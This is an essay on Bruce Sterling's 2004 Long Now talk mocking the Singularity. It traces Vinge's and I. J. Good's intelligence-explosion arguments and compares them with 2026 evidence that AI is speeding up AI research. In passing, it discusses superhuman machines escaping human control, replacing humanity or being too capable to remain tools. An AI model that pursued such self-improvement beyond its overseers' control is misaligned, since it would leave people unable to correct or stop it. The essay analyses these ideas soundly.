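# Bruce Sterling's 2004 talk "The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole"

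## What was Sterling answering, and what record of the talk survives?

On 11 June 2004 the American science fiction writer Bruce Sterling gave a public talk in San Francisco called *The Singularity: Your Future as a Black Hole*. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, used the term "Singularity" for the point at which technology creates greater-than-human intelligence, after which nobody can foresee events. By 2004 the idea had a following among futurists and transhumanists, people who hope to use technology to overcome human limits. Sterling made fun of the idea but treated one part of it as a danger that people might have to act against.

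Sterling edited *Mirrorshades* (1986), the anthology that brought cyberpunk to a wide readership. Cyberpunk is science fiction about computers and life on the social margins. Sterling also wrote *The Difference Engine* with William Gibson and worked as a technology journalist, so he knew both the fiction in which the idea of the Singularity developed and the computer culture that embraced it.

Sterling's host, the Long Now Foundation, is a non-profit organisation that promotes thinking over centuries and millennia. Its best-known project is a clock meant to keep time for 10,000 years. Stewart Brand, a co-founder of the foundation and the creator of the *Whole Earth Catalog*, began its monthly talks in 2003. They were free and usually took place on the second Friday at Fort Mason in San Francisco. According to the foundation's *Seminars About Long-term Thinking* page, they were meant to make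 such thinking "automatic and common instead of difficult and rare". Other talks that season covered asteroid impacts over the next 100,000 years, historic maps and the search for extraterrestrial intelligence.

Sterling was already a friend of the Long Now Foundation, and one who liked to tease it, when he spoke to its audience in 2004. Sterling (2000), in *The Ten-Thousand-Year Clock and Library*, a dinner speech to a Long Now gathering at Stanford University, compared the foundation with the Guild of Saint George, a society that the Victorian critic John Ruskin set up to turn his moral ideas into practical works. He said the clock's great danger was "infant mortality", by which he meant the awkward decades when it would be neither a novelty nor an heirloom. His remedies included a rumour of a second, secret clock and a few burials on the site. He also called the project responsible and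 wise.

### What Vinge had predicted

Vinge dated the name "Singularity" to 1982. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in the science fiction magazine Lightspeed, he recalled telling a panel at an artificial intelligence conference that human-level machines would shake the world, but that superhuman intelligence would make whatever came next "fundamentally unintelligible". He said earlier inventions also had unexpected consequences, but people could understand them once they arrived. Mark Twain could catch up with the twenty-first century in a day or two, he said, while a goldfish could not understand it however much anyone explained.

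Sterling quoted in his talk from Vinge (1993), *Technological Singularity*, which set out the idea at length for a symposium co-sponsored by NASA's Lewis Research Center. Vinge saw four routes to superhuman intelligence. Engineers might build computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks might wake up together with their users. People might become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists might find ways to raise natural human intelligence. The first three routes depend on better hardware. Vinge thought that improving people through networks and interfaces, which he called Intelligence Amplification, was very likely easier than building a mind from scratch, because the hardest design problems are already solved in humans.

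Feedback makes this a Singularity rather than one more impressive invention. Intelligence drives technical progress, so greater intelligence should drive it faster. That progress includes making minds, so the new minds should produce still better ones in less time. Vinge drew an analogy with evolution. Animals mostly solve problems at the pace of natural selection, which tests solutions in the world. Humans can test solutions in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. A mind that tested them faster still would be about as far ahead of us as we are of the animals.

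Vinge took the core of this argument from the mathematician I. J. Good, and quoted the 1965 paper in which Good introduced the "intelligence explosion". Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human being at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of these activities, such a machine "could design even better machines", those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build it in the twentieth century. Vinge accepted Good's account of how machines would improve, but wrote that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits.

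Speed alone would make forecasting hard, but Vinge had a stronger reason to think it would fail. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-equivalent mind that runs very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed for a thousand years might never arrive at one human insight. If minds after the Singularity are to us as we are to dogs, forecasters lack the intellect to predict what follows, and more data would not help. Vinge thought that writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to extrapolate carefully from known science, had met this difficulty first, as "an opaque wall across the future". As a science fiction writer, Sterling therefore had a professional stake in the matter.

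In the essay, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. His acquaintance Charles Platt had pointed out that enthusiasts for artificial intelligence had spent thirty years promising things in thirty years' time, so Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based this on the steady improvement of computer hardware and estimates of how far it still had to go. At a workshop in 1992, most participants agreed that machines would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, which could leave the hardware of the day short by a factor of ten billion. In that case, Vinge wrote, the performance curves would begin to flatten in the early 2000s and the Singularity might never come. Sterling spoke a few months before the start of Vinge's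 2005 to 2030 range. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept to the same schedule.

Vinge was uneasy about the Singularity, though readers sometimes take him for an enthusiast. In the abstract of the original version of his essay, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993), he predicted that the human era would end shortly after superhuman intelligence became possible. In the essay, he counted physical extinction among the possible outcomes and admitted that he would be more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away than from twenty. He did not think anyone could prevent them. He argued that every advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a government which forbids it only ensures that someone else gets it first. Sterling later asked how to slow a Singularity down, and any answer has to address that argument.

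### The remark by von Neumann

The word "singularity" had been applied to technological progress before Vinge used it. In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam published a tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, one of the founders of computing, and recalled a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes it was making in human life. In Ulam's paraphrase, these seemed to be leading towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge quoted the passage but noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman minds. Vinge considered the superhuman part essential, and thought that without it the world would merely have "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed".

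In Brand's summary of the talk, Sterling credits von Neumann with the first statement of the idea, but the quoted wording differs from Ulam's report of the remark. The summary has technology accelerating until it is "mind-boggling and beyond social control or even comprehension". Ulam mentioned neither control nor comprehension. He wrote that life as people know it could not go on, which could be true even if everyone understood what replaced it. The summary's quotation also omits the word "singularity". The new wording attributes Vinge's idea of unintelligibility to von Neumann in the 1950s, making him look like a more complete forerunner than he was. Ulam was already paraphrasing von Neumann, and Brand's text alone does not show whether Sterling or Brand paraphrased the remark again.

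### The black hole, and why Long Now cared

Sterling's title took up a comparison that Brand had already explained in *The Singularity*, a chapter of the 1999 book *The Clock of the Long Now*. Brand first described how a sufficiently massive star, when it dies, collapses until its gravity lets nothing escape, not even light. The event horizon is the boundary of the region from which nothing returns, and the singularity lies at the centre. Brand quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking as saying that scientific laws fail there, and so does "our ability to predict the future".

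When history is compared to a black hole, the horizon matters at least as much as the centre. Vinge told Lightspeed he was interested in the fact that only a few kinds of information can come out of a black hole. A forecaster is like an observer outside the horizon who cannot see in. But a horizon hides things only from those outside it, and a friend of Vinge's in robotics objected on similar grounds that the future is not unintelligible to someone who is "riding the curve of increasing intelligence", as the friend intended to do. Vinge accepted this for people whose own minds machines had amplified. The claim that nobody can know what lies beyond the Singularity therefore applies to people without such amplification who try to predict it from the present.

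Brand also thought that accelerating technology could stretch a society "like taffy", as a black hole's gravity stretches a falling traveller. Some people would be carried over the horizon while others lagged behind, still feeling the pull of a technology they could no longer see. He was more interested in the effects that expecting the Singularity already had than in whether it would happen. People had begun to speak of the near future in months and the distant future in years. They treated anything decades away as unknowable, and had started to see haste, once considered a vice, as decisiveness.

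This was awkward for a foundation with a 10,000-year clock. Some enthusiasts had dated the Singularity to about 2035. If nobody can know anything about the world after that, planning for later centuries looks pointless, and so does building a library or a clock for them. The introduction to Sterling's talk opens with the same point, that long-term thinking must seem "either impossible or irrelevant" where people expect the world to become unimaginable. Brand called the Singularity a frightening prospect, but he assumed that humanity would somehow dodge it and thought that early warning would help. The foundation linked his chapter as background to Sterling's talk, and in 2007 it gave Vinge the same platform for a talk called *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*.

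### What survives of the talk

The Long Now Foundation recorded the talk and still distributes the audio, but sources disagree about its length. The catalogue entry *Bruce Sterling on The Singularity* lists it as 1 hour 16 minutes, while the foundation's podcast feed lists it as 97 minutes 25 seconds. In August 2004, a user of the community site MetaFilter complained in the discussion *In the year ten thousaaaaaaaand* (2004) that the foundation had encoded its talks at 128 kilobits per second. In September, another user apologised in MetaFilter's *One for the Copper Tops* (2004) that the Sterling file was 70 megabytes. At that rate, 70 megabytes holds between 73 and 76 minutes of sound, so the shorter figure probably describes the recording as first distributed. The extra twenty minutes may be audience questions, which usually followed these talks.

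No full transcript seems to be publicly available. The foundation had at least one earlier talk transcribed, by the scenario planner Peter Schwartz (Schwartz, 2003). Such transcripts can contain errors, as that one gives Stewart Brand's name as "Stewart Brian".

Most of what people quote from Sterling's talk therefore comes from Brand. He published his summary, *Bruce Sterling* (Brand, 2004), on 14 June, three days after the event. It condenses more than an hour of speech into roughly a thousand words, and it mixes direct quotation with Brand's own phrasing in a way that is easy to miss. For instance, the line that the Singularity "has no business model" is outside the quotation marks, so the thought is presumably Sterling's, but the wording may be Brand's.

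Anyone with the audio can check the quoted passages, but a sentence missing from the recording could still be something Sterling said the night before the public lecture. Brand dates the seminar 10–11 June, and the lecture took place only on the 11th. For other speakers in the series, Brand's summaries in the Long Now Foundation's feed draw on both the Friday lecture and a small Thursday session with sponsors and friends.

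Written sources allow only indirect checks on Brand's summary, but they mostly support it. Its two passages from Vinge's essay match the original almost word for word, except that they omit the joke about Platt. The von Neumann remark does not match. Brand quotes Sterling complaining about "handwaving" around the "magic" term intelligence, which sounds like Sterling. In the 2000 speech, he had praised a plan to archive dying languages because it needed no "handwaving about magic universal machines". The user who linked the recording on MetaFilter also noted the point that nobody clearly defines the Singularity. That listener's main lesson was that the theory assumes a great many people and institutions will let the Singularity happen, which Brand's summary never says so plainly.

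The only passage of the talk that a listener has transcribed and published is one that Brand left out. It appears in the blog post *Science Fiction Definition via Bruce Sterling*, where Sterling says that a singularity is a great place for a science fiction novel and makes very little sense otherwise. A science fiction writer can announce that a singularity blew through, tore everything apart and left pieces of itself wandering about, "bending the plot any way I want", like the gods on the plains of Troy. Sterling asks why science fiction would use a grand mathematical notion as a source of "plot coupons", the tokens a writer hands out to keep a story moving. He answers by reading out a mock definition of the genre from 1976 by the critic Peter Nicholls. It begins soberly, with speculation based on established facts or on "logical pseudofacts", then moves abruptly to slimy aliens, naked victims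 and whip-wielding androids, all "written in the gothic mode". Vinge had described careful writers as stopped by a wall across the future, whereas Sterling describes writers who found the singularity very useful in their stories.

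## Why did Sterling think a Singularity was unlikely?

Brand briefly recorded four reasons for Sterling's doubt. Sterling thought that the idea was out of date, that it depended on an undefined word, that earlier world-changing technologies had faded or become ordinary, and that the Singularity had no business model.

### An idea showing its age

Sterling told the audience that the Singularity was "an end-of-history notion", and that like most such notions, "it is showing its age". Brand adds, in his own words, that it was almost 2005 and the world was still intelligible. He also notes that computer networks had accelerated wildly but water networks had not, and that there was a shortage of water.

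Part of Sterling's argument is that people have announced the end of history many times and history has carried on, so a new announcement deserves little trust. That is a reasonable starting point, but it cannot distinguish a bad forecast from one whose date has not arrived. Vinge had said a Singularity before 2005 would surprise him, so he expected the world to still be intelligible in 2004. He also did not expect it to become unintelligible gradually. He wrote that the runaway would probably be faster than any earlier technical revolution, and that the event that set it off might surprise even the researchers responsible.

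A theory in which everything looks normal until the last moment is hard to test, but Vinge named some signs to watch for. Automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs until there was true technological unemployment, and radical ideas would become commonplace ever faster. If hardware performance levelled off, that would count against a Singularity. Sterling could have gone through this list in 2004, but in Brand's account he did not.

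The remark about water is the stronger part of the objection. Brand's introduction had described the Singularity as the runaway acceleration of technology in general, and water pipes are a technology that improves only as fast as construction work and public budgets allow. But Vinge's mechanism needs only machine intelligence to accelerate, not water mains, because machines that do intellectual work can also help design their successors.

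Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who expects superintelligence by 2030, gives a current version of this reply in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). He concedes that AI systems are still worse than people at almost everything. The latest can solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions with a million-dollar reward each, but cannot do his video editor's job. Patel argues that AI research is unusually easy to automate because a computer can check much of the progress. He also argues that a better learning method tends to help with many tasks at once, so progress concentrated in AI research could spread to other kinds of work.

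Sterling's observation is still a good argument against the idea that everything else would change at the same speed. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. He found that AI had advanced far beyond most forecasts in mathematics and programming but had not yet had a large effect on GDP or employment.

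The idea no longer looks dated. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, revised its dates on 10 November 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slowed development substantially. These dates fall inside Vinge's range. However, the post also reports that less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress as much as the newest evidence implied, so the model could be wrong again, in either direction.

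Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, gives 2040 as his median date for full automation, ten years after the end of Vinge's range. In a conversation that Patel (2026) published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gave around a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance above 50%. They differ mainly over whether AI could keep making itself much better with a fixed stock of computers and data. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence to be very confident that it could.

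Recent experience is a reason not to rely too heavily on the later dates. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like those of the Millennium Prize. Todd says AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although fully validating the result could take several years.

### Dividing by zero

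Sterling thought people arrived at infinities when discussing the Singularity because they used the word "intelligence" loosely. If you do not define your terms, he said, it is "very easy to divide by zero and reach infinite exponential speed". He was joking, but he was criticizing both the mathematics and the word.

Suppose the level of machine intelligence, x, grows at a constant 10% a year, so that its rate of growth, x′, is 0.1x. If today's level is 1, then the level after t years is x = e^(0.1t). This is ordinary exponential growth, in which intelligence doubles about every seven years but never becomes infinite.

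Now suppose that smarter machines also speed up research, so that the percentage growth rate rises in proportion to x. The equation becomes x′ = 0.1x². Dividing both sides by x² and integrating gives 1 − 1/x = 0.1t, and therefore x = 1/(1 − 0.1t). The two curves start together and then part:

| Years (t) | x′ = 0.1x | x′ = 0.1x² |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.7 | 100 |
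| 10 | 2.7 | infinite |

In the right-hand column, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and each later one half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. Mathematicians call this a finite-time blow-up, meaning growth that reaches infinity at a definite date. At t = 10 the formula divides 1 by 0, as in Sterling's joke. This growth is not exponential, though Vinge had also written of an "exponential runaway".

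Sterling is right about the mathematical metaphor. A machine built from finite matter and energy can't become infinitely intelligent. If a formula predicts that it will in year ten, the sensible conclusion is that the formula stopped describing the machine some time before then.

He also has a point about the word, because intelligence has no natural unit. The same process can be measured by y = 1 − 1/x, which ranks machines in the same order because a higher x always gives a higher y. But y equals 0.1t, so it rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 over the ten years in which x explodes. Anyone who says that intelligence will explode therefore has to say what x measures.

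Most of this doesn't apply to Good's argument, which requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines, not infinite growth. Suppose that some physical limit stops growth at 1,000 times today's level, so that x′ = 0.1x²(1 − x/1000). Intelligence then passes 100 shortly before year ten and 500 shortly after it, and levels off near 1,000. People who stayed at level 1 are still far behind. In the debate with Kokotajlo, Erdil described growth of this shape, in which a feedback loop runs for many orders of magnitude before it "fizzles out", and meanwhile delivers perhaps ten years of progress in six months.

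Good's argument doesn't justify his claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen. Even if every machine can design a better one, the improvements may shrink. If the first adds 1 to the level of intelligence, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, intelligence keeps rising forever, but the total gain never exceeds 2 and there is no explosion. Whether the gains shrink or grow depends on how hard AI research becomes, which we can only learn from evidence.

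Some evidence of this feedback now exists. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, looked for it inside Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team spent 11 weeks examining internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewing roughly 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the baseline as March 2024 to October 2025 and the uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

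METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. So machines now speed up the design of better machines, which Good could only suppose in 1965.

A doubling of the pace is still a long way from a demonstrated explosion, because it does not show whether the next round of gains will be larger or smaller. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Outsiders cannot easily check how likely that is, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.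 The company wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers.

Sterling's complaint about definitions also applies to the measurement. Lorica reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other laboratories are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, which may be a poor guide to messier work. Cindy Wu, one of Patel's critics, objected that "climbing a metric involves defining it", and that turning fuzzy concepts into measures a machine cannot game is most of the work. Patel replied that one could measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, or how many open mathematical problems it solves. These are the kind of definitions Sterling found missing in 2004, though each covers only part of what people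 mean by intelligence.

Sterling thought clever people had not noticed the gap because the idea appealed so strongly to them: "if we smart guys were more like we already are, we'd be godlike." He added that "a mathematician's smooth line on a 2D graph" had excused believers from raising funds or persuading voters. This may well describe some enthusiasts of the time, but it has no bearing on whether they were wrong. It also fits Vinge badly, since he expected superhuman minds to end the human era.

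### The bomb, LSD and computer viruses

Sterling then looked for earlier events that resembled a Singularity, and picked the atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses. The bomb was sudden, changed the world and seemed to promise a new era. LSD at least feels world-changing to the person who takes it. Viruses multiply exponentially across the internet. By 2004, in Brand's words, LSD was "pretty much gone", and "Mr. Atom" had turned out not to be a friend and had blended in with other tools and problems. Brand does not record what Sterling thought had happened to the viruses.

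Sterling's argument relies on absorption, which is how people and institutions adopt a new technology and change their work to use it. If society absorbed even the atomic bomb, it could presumably absorb intelligent machines.

The atomic bomb, LSD and computer viruses each have something in common with a Singularity, but none of them could improve itself. The bomb is the closest in its physics, because a splitting atom releases neutrons that split other atoms, which keeps the reaction going. But the reaction ends in about a millionth of a second and doesn't produce a better bomb. Physicists had to design the next one. LSD acts on the mind, so it loosely resembles Vinge's plan to amplify human intelligence. To start a runaway process, it would have had to make chemists better at inventing drugs that made them better chemists. A computer virus copies itself, but the copies are no more capable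 than the original, and a human programmer writes the improved version.

This matters because absorbing an invention takes time. Governments, doctors and network administrators could adjust to these inventions because human designers set the pace of change. Vinge claimed that superhuman designers would set a faster one. His preferred precedent was the rise of humankind, which other animals have never absorbed. One analogy is no better a basis for prediction than Sterling's three, but it includes the feature that his examples lack. The AI that METR studied also has some of that feature, since it already helps design its successors.

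The precedents of the atomic bomb and LSD are more useful as a warning about first impressions. The bomb did not bring the new era people hoped for, and LSD mostly changed how the world felt to its users. People who feel that everything has changed may be describing their own mood. Still, a technology can become ordinary without becoming safe, as the bomb has.

### No business model

In Brand's summary, the Singularity feels like an idea from the dot-com bubble of the 1990s because it has no business model. Many internet companies of that period had attracted investors without any clear way to make money, and the crash was a recent memory in 2004. The summary's wording may be Brand's or Sterling's, but Sterling himself wrote that the Singularity has no business model in a short essay for Edge (2013), a website that asks scientists and writers one question a year. That year its editor, John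 Brockman, asked what people should worry about, and Sterling replied that the Singularity was not worth the trouble.

The essay turns the quip into an argument about motives. Ray Kurzweil, the best-known proponent of the Singularity, had just taken an engineering job at Google. Sterling thought that Google, a "firmly commercial enterprise", would never pay for a cataclysm that ended the human era. He wrote that "no major power group in our society is interested in provoking one", and that nobody who mattered saw a reason to. He also wrote that all the symptoms were absent, since hardware was not accelerating beyond control and "self-aware" machines were no closer than in the 1960s.

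An unnamed commentator in Edge's *Hey, Let's Spend $400 Billion Researching "The Singularity"*, a self-described sceptic about superhuman AI, took Sterling's side. Others objected within days, and the futurist George Dvorsky collected several replies and added his own. In *Bruce Sterling Thinks Artificial Intelligence Has Jumped the Shark*, Dvorsky (2013) cited one AI researcher's estimate that replacing keyword search with real question-answering would be worth roughly a trillion dollars. He pointed to IBM's Watson, which had beaten the champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and to computers that traded shares in milliseconds. He argued that armed forces would want such systems too, and that the Pentagon would not let other countries get ahead. Sterling had seen Google's hiring of Kurzweil as a prophet settling down to a normal job, but Dvorsky saw it as a sign of commercial interest in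 AI.

Dvorsky also accused Sterling of a common mistake, the belief that a Singularity requires self-aware machines that mimic the brain. Highly specialised systems could pass beyond human understanding without being aware of anything. This is a good reply but a little unfair to Sterling, since Vinge himself had written of computers that "wake up".

Dvorsky quotes two other critics. Gary Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that Sterling's "optimism has little to do with reality". Kevin Drum of *Mother Jones* wrote that if people never achieve true AI, the reason will be some technological barrier, and "it sure won't be because nobody's interested". He argued that a Singularity, if one came, would be "a natural evolution of AI" and would happen whether or not anyone had devised a business model for it.

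Drum's point is decisive. Sterling asked who would buy a Singularity, and the answer may well be nobody. But customers can pay for better search, software and weapons, and each sale funds the next improvement. As in Vinge's argument about competition, these improvements could lead to a Singularity without any participant wanting one.

AI companies have since begun to earn large revenues. Todd reports that superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of prediction, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026. The two companies had reached $100 billion by July. Anthropic's annualised revenue alone was around $65 billion in September, while *AI 2027*, an unusually aggressive scenario, had projected $38 billion for the largest AI company that month. Revenue does not measure profit, and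 Todd thinks his own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of the year may be too high. Even so, the industry no longer resembles a dot-com start-up with no customers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) even uses revenue as one way to estimate when AI will be able to replace a company's programmers.

Sterling's claim that nobody important has an interest in the matter has held up no better. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra explains that the company meets it if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and if automation of that research is a plausible cause. In early November 2026, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document an American company files before it sells shares to the public, that it might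 imminently meet this threshold. Cotra concluded from METR's report that the company had probably already crossed it.

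## What did Sterling fear, and how did Sterling think a Singularity could be slowed?

Sterling mocked the Singularity, but Brand wrote that Sterling also treated runaway technology as "a genuine threat worth alleviating". The way Sterling sorted people's responses to the threat shows what he feared.

Sterling listed five kinds of reaction to the Singularity. Most people didn't know about it and didn't care. The "superbian transhumanists", a name apparently coined from the Latin for pride, presumably looked forward to becoming superhuman. Passive believers just waited, an attitude Sterling called the Rapture of the Nerds, after the Christian belief that God will carry believers up to heaven. A fourth group was terrified, but it was shrinking because its members were too fashionable to fear the same apocalypse for long. The fifth group, a resistance, wanted people to give up selected technologies.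 Sterling called its members "killjoys", a pun on the name of the computer scientist Bill Joy.

Others besides Sterling made the religious joke. The American Interest's *Humanity 2.0* (2007) discusses science fiction about the Singularity under the heading "The Rapture for Nerds". One of its examples is Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, in which people wake from suspended animation to find that everyone else has left for some unknown realm, much as the Rapture would leave unbelievers behind. Even a sympathetic writer on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a non-profit concerned with technological dangers, could not decide whether the Singularity was a spiritual or a technological belief.

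Sterling sympathised with the resistance. "Human cognition becoming industrialized is something I actually worry about," he said. Brand does not record an explanation, but the natural comparison is with weaving, which factories took over from skilled workers, producing cloth cheaply, in bulk and on the owners' terms. The same could happen to thinking without any machine becoming superhuman, so Sterling could consistently have this fear while doubting the Singularity.

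Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has since described something very similar as a goal. In *Abundant Intelligence*, Altman (2025) wrote that he wanted "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week". He also expects the cost of intelligence to fall close to the cost of electricity.

### Believers and their smooth curve

Sterling compared believers in the Singularity with people who write computer viruses. He said both groups were loosely associated, passionately focused and basically gentle, and that the authorities could easily round them up. He said believers saw no need for politics because they expected the self-feeding process behind their smooth curve to bring about the Singularity without it.

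This was fair to some of them in 2004. That November, Ray Kurzweil and Terry Grossman published *Fantastic Voyage: Live Long Enough to Live Forever*, which offered ageing readers ways to prolong their lives until technology could make them immortal.

Others were already organising. Eliezer Yudkowsky had co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the development of AI, but came to think that a carelessly designed superhuman machine could be disastrous. In 2004 he published a proposal for what a superhuman machine should aim to do. The same year the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the sociologist James Hughes founded the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Hughes argued in *Citizen Cyborg* that democratic governments should regulate human enhancement and make it widely available. These groups were small and had little influence, but they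 did not treat accelerating technology as a reason to stay out of politics, since people who believe an event is inevitable can still care a great deal about how it turns out.

### Life after a Singularity

Sterling credited Vinge with a rich idea, and said that in science fiction "it is more important to be fruitfully mistaken than dully accurate". He then predicted what would happen if some kind of Singularity did arrive, even though the theory rules out such predictions. The people living in it would not feel that they were "post" anything, and would find most of their lives banal. There would be several Singularities on different schedules, and more would keep coming. It would all be messy, and people would still die.

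Most of this concerns how life would feel, and Sterling could guess at that without knowing what anyone would invent, because people get used to things. But he assumed that the inhabitants would be people, or at least creatures that think much as people do. If superhuman machines replaced humanity, which Vinge thought possible, the fact that they found their world ordinary would be little comfort.

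The prediction about death is more likely to hold than it seems, even if medicine abolishes ageing. If people never aged but had a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of a fatal accident, each person's chance of outliving the Long Now Foundation's 10,000-year clock would be 0.999 to the power of 10,000, or about one in 22,000. Backup copies of a mind might improve the odds, if a copy counts as the same person.

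Altman made a similar prediction about ordinary life in *The Gentle Singularity*, published on 10 June 2025. It begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He expected that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. He described how people who had been amazed that AI could write a beautiful paragraph soon wondered when it would write a novel. He wrote, "This is how the singularity goes: wonders become routine, and then table stakes," meaning that people come to expect them as a minimum.

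Altman found this reassuring. Whole classes of jobs would disappear, but the world would grow rich so quickly that it could consider new social policies. People would adapt as they had after the industrial revolution. He wanted developers to first solve the alignment problem, which he described as making sure AI systems pursue what people collectively want over the long term, and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available.

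Altman's argument that the Singularity will be gentle relies on the kind of curve Sterling had mocked. Progress "always looks vertical looking forward and flat going backwards", Altman wrote, "but it's one smooth curve". This is true of exponential growth. If capability doubles every year, the coming year will always add as much as all of history has added so far, and no single year marks a sudden break. But that depends on a constant doubling time. In the same essay, Altman suggested that AI might help researchers do a decade's work in a year or even a month. Each doubling would then come sooner than the one before, and society would have to absorb the changes faster and faster.

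Sterling went straight from describing a banal future to asking how to slow a Singularity down, so he clearly did not think that familiarity made it safe. Zvi Mowshowitz made the same objection to Altman in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accusing him of trying to convince readers that everything would be fine when "the default is for everything to be not fine".

### Where relinquishment came from

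The resistance took its programme from Joy's *Wired* essay *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). Joy was chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems and had created new technology himself. He said his unease began with a conversation with Kurzweil in a hotel bar in autumn 1998, and he came to believe that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make humans "an endangered species".

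Joy thought these technologies were more dangerous than nuclear weapons in one respect. A bomb requires rare materials and large, visible plants, while a small group with the right knowledge might make a dangerous organism or machine that could then copy itself. Controlling materials is not enough if knowledge is the scarce ingredient. In *Bill Joy At TED*, Danaylov (2010) quotes him as saying, "the only realistic alternative I see is relinquishment". Joy meant limiting both the development of overly dangerous technologies and the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He was encouraged by the United States' decision to give up biological weapons, which led"to an international treaty. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath.

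Believers in accelerating technology answered Joy within weeks. KurzweilAI's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), which first appeared on Extropy.org, dismissed his ideas about relinquishment as unrealistic and criticized him for ignoring people who had studied the subject for years. In his talk, Sterling considered the practical question of what could make anyone relinquish anything, and Brand records three answers.

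### A Nobel Prize for restraint

Sterling's gentlest proposal for slowing a Singularity was to change which work earns scientific prestige. Scientists had honoured their most dangerous new fields, such as nuclear physics. He suggested that they honour "the most responsible restraint" instead, with a "Relinquishment Nobel". Scientists choose their problems partly to win the respect of other scientists, so this should change what they work on without the need for police.

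The prize would have worse drawbacks than the money spent on it. Scientists would abandon useful work, since the research that makes a pathogen more dangerous can also help to make a vaccine. Judges would struggle to reward people for discoveries that nobody made, and the most impressive candidates would be those who had already come close to something terrible.

The nearest precedent is Joseph Rotblat, a physicist who left the American atomic bomb project in 1944 for reasons of conscience and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize for his work against nuclear weapons. His colleagues finished the bomb without him, half a century before he received the prize. Paul Berg is a less clear precedent. In 1974 he led a group of biologists who called for a pause in certain experiments with recombinant DNA, genetic material joined from different sources. His 1980 Nobel Prize was for his research on recombinant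 DNA rather than for the pause. The pause worked for a while because the field was small and its leaders agreed on it.

Competition could make this way of slowing a Singularity fail. A prize influences only people who want it, so one capable laboratory that prefers money or military advantage can continue its work.

### Commercialization

Sterling also suggested that commerce might destroy the prestige of science. Scientists would become mercenaries, either "put-upon Dilberts", after the miserable office engineer of the comic strip, or "top-secret mandarins". Ambitious people would lose interest in the work. Secrecy would slow research further, because researchers who can't read each other's results have to repeat each other's mistakes. But science would no longer be open, so the public couldn't check what companies are making. Sterling warned that the result would still be dangerous.

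The AI industry has tested Sterling's idea for slowing a Singularity, and he was right about the secrecy. The redactions Anthropic made in METR's assessment may slow Anthropic's rivals, but they also make it harder for outsiders to judge the danger.

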